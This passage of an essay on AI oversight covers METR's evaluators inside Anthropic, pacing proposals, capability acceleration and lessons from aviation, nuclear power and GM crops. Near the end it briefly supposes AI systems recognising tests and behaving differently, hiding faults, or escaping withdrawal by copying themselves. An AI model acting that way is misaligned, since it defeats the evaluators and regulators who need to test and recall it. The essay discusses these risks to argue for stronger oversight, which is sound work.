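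METR was willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Critics think this falls well short of a real check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

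METR's published disagreement partly addresses the objection that the evaluators lack independence, but not the objection that they lack authority. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. If METR found that a model was dangerous, it could tell the public, but Anthropic could still release the model.

### Whether development slowed

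Promises to slow down mean little if development continues at the same speed. The table compares the main proposals with their results as of early December.

| Proposal | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside every frontier developer | Six METR staff at Anthropic, and a voluntary accord in which six companies endorsed outside evaluation |
| Limits on pace among companies in democratic countries | Support in principle, with Amodei still proposing speed limits as part of a future law |
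| Agreements with authoritarian governments | A hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents |

AI companies kept releasing new models, although the industry had agreed that it ought to slow down. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and by mid-November the research group Epoch AI was publishing tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The release dates gave outsiders no sign of a slowdown, but they don't prove that safety work got less time, since a company can release small improvements often and test them well.

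Measurements of ability point the same way. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year and would have grown by more than half in the ten weeks between Amodei's first essay and METR's update.

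Models did less well on work that needs judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the tenfold figure overstates general progress, but progress in the abilities it measures shows no sign of slowing.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities inside Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

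Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what this acceleration implies for researchers' productivity. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If better methods account for the whole acceleration, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery without extra computing power takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times. Each new discovery is also harder than the last, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The company's staff informally put the figure at twelve.

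Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, stresses that this result is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the simple formula. If it is even roughly right, public pressure has to work against a process that is getting faster. A call for pacing came two months after the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, and it took another month to put six evaluators in an office.

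None of this proves that pacing has failed. METR's comparison covers the year to October, most of which came before the promise. The models it tested in November had probably been in development for months. After the break-in, OpenAI did stop training for two weeks, and companies may have delayed other work without announcing it. Pacing is also still vaguely defined, because no company has published a speed that it promises not to exceed.

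*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also wants to pace. Both OpenAI and Anthropic, Amodei's company, have strong reasons to delay pacing. According to Basu, Anthropic was aiming for a stock market value above $2 trillion when it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who pay that price are counting on rapid growth.

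### Public opinion among the other causes

Judging by the dates, public alarm explains only part of what the companies did in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR tested for dangers from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, and the employees' letter came in August. Coxon's post may have affected when Amodei published his plan and how many people read it, but most of the ideas predated the post.

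The incidents themselves probably influenced the companies more than the public's objections did. Amodei names the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and OpenAI paused training after the same event. Both companies would have had reason to tighten their security even without press coverage, because agents that attack outsiders can also attack the company that runs them. But few executives would admit that they acted because of bad publicity rather than the evidence.

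Staff also have a strong influence on companies, which the public can easily mistake for its own. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had made them choose it. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible. A few thousand people can build frontier models, and companies compete fiercely for them. Because they understand the work, they can tell better than customers which developer is careless, and losing one of them does a company more damage than losing a customer.

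Insiders also seem to need the public. Coxon's resignation mattered much more than losing one researcher normally would, because millions of people read about it and politicians then had to say something. In this episode, the public mainly helped by passing a warning from people who understood the danger to people with the power to act on it. This is useful, but it depends on staff being willing to speak and able to bear the consequences.

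The companies' different responses also suggest that public opinion did not play a large role. In the weeks after Amodei's essay, only Anthropic gave METR a permanent place in its offices, although OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI faced the same public outcry. Anthropic was already more committed to outside evaluation, its staff were unusually worried, and it was preparing to sell shares. Any of these could explain the difference better than the outcry does.

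Public opinion may have had hidden effects, such as leading a board to quietly drop a risky project, and nobody can know what would have happened in September without Coxon's post. People also remember the cases where somebody responded, and a list of every petition and protest that an AI company ignored would probably make the public look less influential. Even where the response was real, as with Anthropic's evaluators, the company set the terms and can end the arrangement. Only a law like the one Amodei proposes would let METR's staff continue their work there after reporting something that Anthropic badly wanted to keep quiet.

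## Trust and control in aviation, nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Aviation, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops all have regulators with the legal power to stop them. Boeing cannot dismiss the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether its aircraft may fly in the United States, whereas METR's staff can work inside Anthropic only as long as the company lets them. All three industries also have decades of experience with public trust and distrust, so their histories help separate what trust achieved from what inspectors, courts and markets did.

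### Why flying is safe

Aviation has an excellent safety record, and Altman and Amodei both hold it up as a model for AI. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from NASA and ten aviation regulators, reports a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Only one passenger had been killed on a US airline in more than ten years.

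Passengers can't inspect an airliner, so they rely on people who can. Before selling a new aircraft, a manufacturer has to get the design certified by showing the FAA that it meets the agency's safety rules. The FAA also orders repairs when faults turn up later. It issued 1,809 of these orders from 2013 to 2017, about one a day (Department of Transportation, 2020).

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes but doesn't certify aircraft, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in Boston in 2013, for example, the board blamed Boeing for the design and the FAA for failing to notice the fault, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

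Most mistakes don't cause a crash, and investigators would never hear of them unless somebody reported them. In 1974 TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain weeks earlier, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots. NASA's *CALLBACK* says the FAA then asked NASA, which had no role in punishing pilots, to run a confidential reporting system. NASA removes the names of people and companies from each report, and the FAA promises not to use the reports for discipline (NASA, 2021). The system has collected more than 2 million reports since 1976, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

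In aviation, the trust that helps to keep the technology under control is pilots' and mechanics' trust in NASA, which collects their safety reports, not passengers' trust in airlines. Pilots who expected a report to be used to discipline them would not file it.

The record also depends on airliner designs changing slowly. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2016) asks why experts can know how reliable a jetliner is but can't know the same about a reactor. Manufacturers make cautious changes to designs that have already flown for millions of hours, and they learn from that experience. There are far fewer reactors, and their operators can't learn about rare failures in the same way.

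### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX updated an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new, larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots, whose manual did not mention MCAS, lost control, and all 189 people on board died. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157.

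Boeing's employees had done much of the certification. The FAA lets manufacturers' staff approve designs on its behalf, and in many cases they do more than 90% of the work. *Trust and technology*, a study of FAA certification, gives a good reason for this, arguing that regulators can't know a complex machine as well as the people who build it, so they end up judging whether to trust those people. Most of the world's aviation regulators delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation is not unsafe in itself if the regulator stays involved.

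The FAA did not stay involved enough to understand MCAS. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure".

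People went on trusting certification after the checks behind it had weakened. The FAA used to select and supervise the representatives who certified aircraft on its behalf, but in 2005 it let qualifying manufacturers choose their own. A former chairman of the accident investigation board warned in an article carried by Skift (2013) that this was a slide towards self-certification. Crashes remained rare, which made the warning easy to ignore. But much of that record came from aircraft designed under the older arrangement, so it was weak evidence that the new one would catch a fault like the one in the 737 MAX's MCAS software.

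Penalties did little to make up for the weaker checks. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement investigations. The payment was about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit it had made over roughly the period of the violations.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

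Passengers' distrust had much less influence than that of foreign regulators, who could close their airspace to the MAX. In a poll about seven weeks after the grounding, Ipsos (2019) found that 57% of Americans considered price the most important factor in buying a ticket, while 3% named the aircraft's maker or model. When Ipsos (2020) reminded people of the crashes, only 26% said they were likely to fly on a MAX straight away. But most of the same sample ranked the maker or model near the bottom of their concerns when buying a ticket.

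The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA and restored the agency's power to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery.

These reforms did not prevent another failure. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and investigators found that four critical bolts were missing (Walsh, *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*). The FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month without needing passengers to boycott Boeing, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after inspecting the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025).

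The FAA then tested whether it could trust Boeing to issue certificates again. From September 2025, the two issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reports comparable quality whoever issued them, and it returned the job fully to Boeing in July. This is a good example of calibrated trust, because the agency compared Boeing's work with its own before relying on it. But the comparison covered only how well Boeing builds its aircraft, so it would not have caught MCAS, which was part of the approved design.

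### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* argues that the accident made Americans much more worried about nuclear power and that they successfully demanded stricter regulation. About 60% of Americans had supported building nuclear plants before the accident. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump’s resurrection of the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant*, argues that views about the safety of new plants hardly changed. Both could be right, since people may turn against building more plants without changing their minds about how safe they are. The opinion piece also cites several studies that found no rise in cancer near the site, so the public reacted strongly to an accident that did little measurable harm.

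The effects of the reaction are harder to establish. *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, blames new rules for soaring costs and a halt in new construction that lasted almost three decades. Koomey disputes this familiar account in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, when the industry already faced serious economic problems.

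The accident can't explain the cancellations that came before it, and it probably doesn't explain all of the other 60%, because reactors were still expensive after 1979. Regulation and public opposition may also have contributed, since both had begun to cause delays earlier in the 1970s. The dates weaken the claim that one accident destroyed the industry, but they don't show how much each cause contributed.

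Some of the new rules clearly addressed what had gone wrong. Operators at Three Mile Island had misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water, so the regulator required better training, clearer control rooms and proper emergency plans. Those changes made working reactors safer, which opposition to new plants did not do. Where utilities burned coal instead, air pollution killed people but attracted less attention.

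The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985, beside the site of America's most famous nuclear accident. Though unpopular, it ran under stricter rules for 34 years and closed in 2019, 15 years before its licence would have expired. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand as reasons American reactors have been closing, so market conditions probably had more to do with the closure than distrust did.

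The Chernobyl explosion in 1986 was far deadlier, and secrecy helped cause it. Soviet officials knew that the reactor's shutdown system could briefly increase its power but had not properly warned the operators. Soviet citizens had no real way to refuse the plant. Italians, by contrast, voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and the country had closed its last reactors by 1990. France kept its reactors and built more. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* describes how protests and accidents held back the industry in the West. Their effect depended on whether a country's institutions gave opponents a way to stop the industry.

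Engineers made the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors safer by modifying them, and some then ran for decades. Closing Italy's plants did not make those reactors any safer.

### Britain's GM Nation? debate

In 2003 the British government held a national debate called GM Nation? before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. A board independent of ministers organised it, according to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003). Workshops of mainly ordinary people first decided which questions mattered. Coghlan's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* reports that at least 8,000 people then attended more than 600 meetings, and others sent some 1,200 letters.

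More than half of the participants said that Britain should not introduce GM crops under any circumstances, and only 2% were happy to eat GM food, according to a news report reposted by the campaign site GMWatch. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* adds that people's attitudes hardened the more they engaged with the subject, and that many mistrusted both the government and multinational companies. In the company-backed forums on AI, by contrast, opinion mostly became more favourable after discussion. Public engagement can therefore move opinion in either direction, so a company or government that uses it to build trust may not succeed.

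The people at the meetings were volunteers, and many probably already had strong views. To check the results, independent evaluators commissioned a survey of 1,363 people chosen to represent the population. Overall opposition to GM food was 36%, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The public was more uncertain than the meetings suggested. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% thought too little was known about long-term effects on health, while 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. Support for regulators separate from government was 79%.

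The evaluators thought the debate needed more time, more careful design and probably a little more money. The Open University approves of letting the workshops set the questions but agrees that the process was rushed, and adds that it came too late. GMWatch reports that campaigners believed several ministers had already decided in favour of GM crops.

In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize in principle. It refused GM beet and oilseed rape because large field trials had found that the weedkillers used with them left less food for wildlife. The refusals were therefore based on evidence about farming, and the debate had little to do with them. Within weeks Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it, saying that the government's conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers grew no GM crops commercially for at least the next 20 years.

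The big supermarket chains had begun removing GM ingredients from their own brands in 1998 and 1999, years before the debate, because they feared losing customers. Shoppers could easily refuse GM food, since the non-GM version was on the same shelf and tasted the same. A few large chains dominated the market, so farmers had little reason to grow a crop that those chains would not buy.

The British public's opposition kept GM crops out of the country's fields and GM food off most of its shelves, which is better evidence for the consent argument than anything in the recent history of AI. The opposition succeeded even though decades of GM food in other countries have not revealed the damage to health that many Britons feared. Consumers could have blocked a dangerous crop in the same way, but only if they disliked it.

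### Comparison with advanced AI

The table compares the conditions that helped or hindered control in each industry with those for advanced AI.

| | Airliners | Nuclear power | GM crops in Britain | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of failure | Crashes are obvious, design faults are not | Big accidents are obvious, smaller ones may not be | Any harm would be slow and hard to trace | Some break-ins come to light, but a model may hide its faults |
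| Time to correct it | Days to ground a fleet, months to repair it | Often years | A season to stop planting, longer if genes spread | Hours to withdraw a model the developer still controls |
| Number of firms | Two make most large airliners | Few builders, more operators | A few seed companies and supermarket chains | A handful of frontier developers |
| Ability to refuse | Passengers seldom choose by model | Voters and neighbours can oppose a plant | Easy for shoppers if labels are clear | People can avoid a chatbot, but not its effects on others |
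| Authority able to stop it | National regulators | National regulators | Government and the European Union | The EU can restrict sales, but the US has no general power to block a release |

Advanced AI resembles aviation in that ordinary customers can't see the most important faults and have little power to correct them. The airline industry became safe anyway because it had strong regulators, independent investigators and a good system for reporting mistakes. AI has only the beginnings of these, so its safety would have to depend more on public trust than aviation's ever did. Comparing AI to GM crops supports the consent argument better but is less accurate, because a supermarket can replace GM soya with ordinary soya, while a hospital or software company that gives up AI may lose a real advantage.

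An industry with only a few firms is easier to inspect, because the regulator can put staff in all of them, but the regulator can also become dependent on them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. A national AI regulator might oversee just two or three domestic companies, and the government might be relying on the same companies to stay ahead of China.

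Speed is a more serious problem. The two MAX crashes were 132 days apart, and the FAA did not ground the aircraft in that time even though it had estimated the danger. At the rate METR measured, the length of the software tasks AI can handle would more than double in 132 days. An equally slow AI regulator could still be studying one model's failure while companies were using a much more capable one.

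Airliners and reactors are also poor models for AI because an AI system may recognise a test and behave more carefully during it. Regulators can ground an aircraft, but an order to withdraw an AI system might have no effect if the system had escaped by copying itself elsewhere, or if thieves had stolen it. Aviation regulators could learn from the crash in Indonesia because it left the rest of the world intact, which might not be true of the worst AI accident.

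In other ways, AI should be easier to control. A developer can run the same model through a million simulated emergencies and record everything it does, while nuclear engineers can't destroy reactors on that scale to study accidents. The developer can also update every copy it hosts in an afternoon. These advantages could partly make up for AI's short history if the tests resemble real use so closely that the model can't detect the difference.

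Confidential reporting would be the easiest part of aviation's system to copy, because it doesn't require anyone to know how to certify a model as safe. An engineer who saw an AI agent nearly escape its controls could report it to a neutral body, without having to resign to be heard, as Coxon did. Companies would have to agree not to punish the engineer, and a law could make them. The reports would then need to reach a regulator that could act on patterns in them, since NASA can warn of a dangerous aircraft through its reporting system but only the FAA can ground it.
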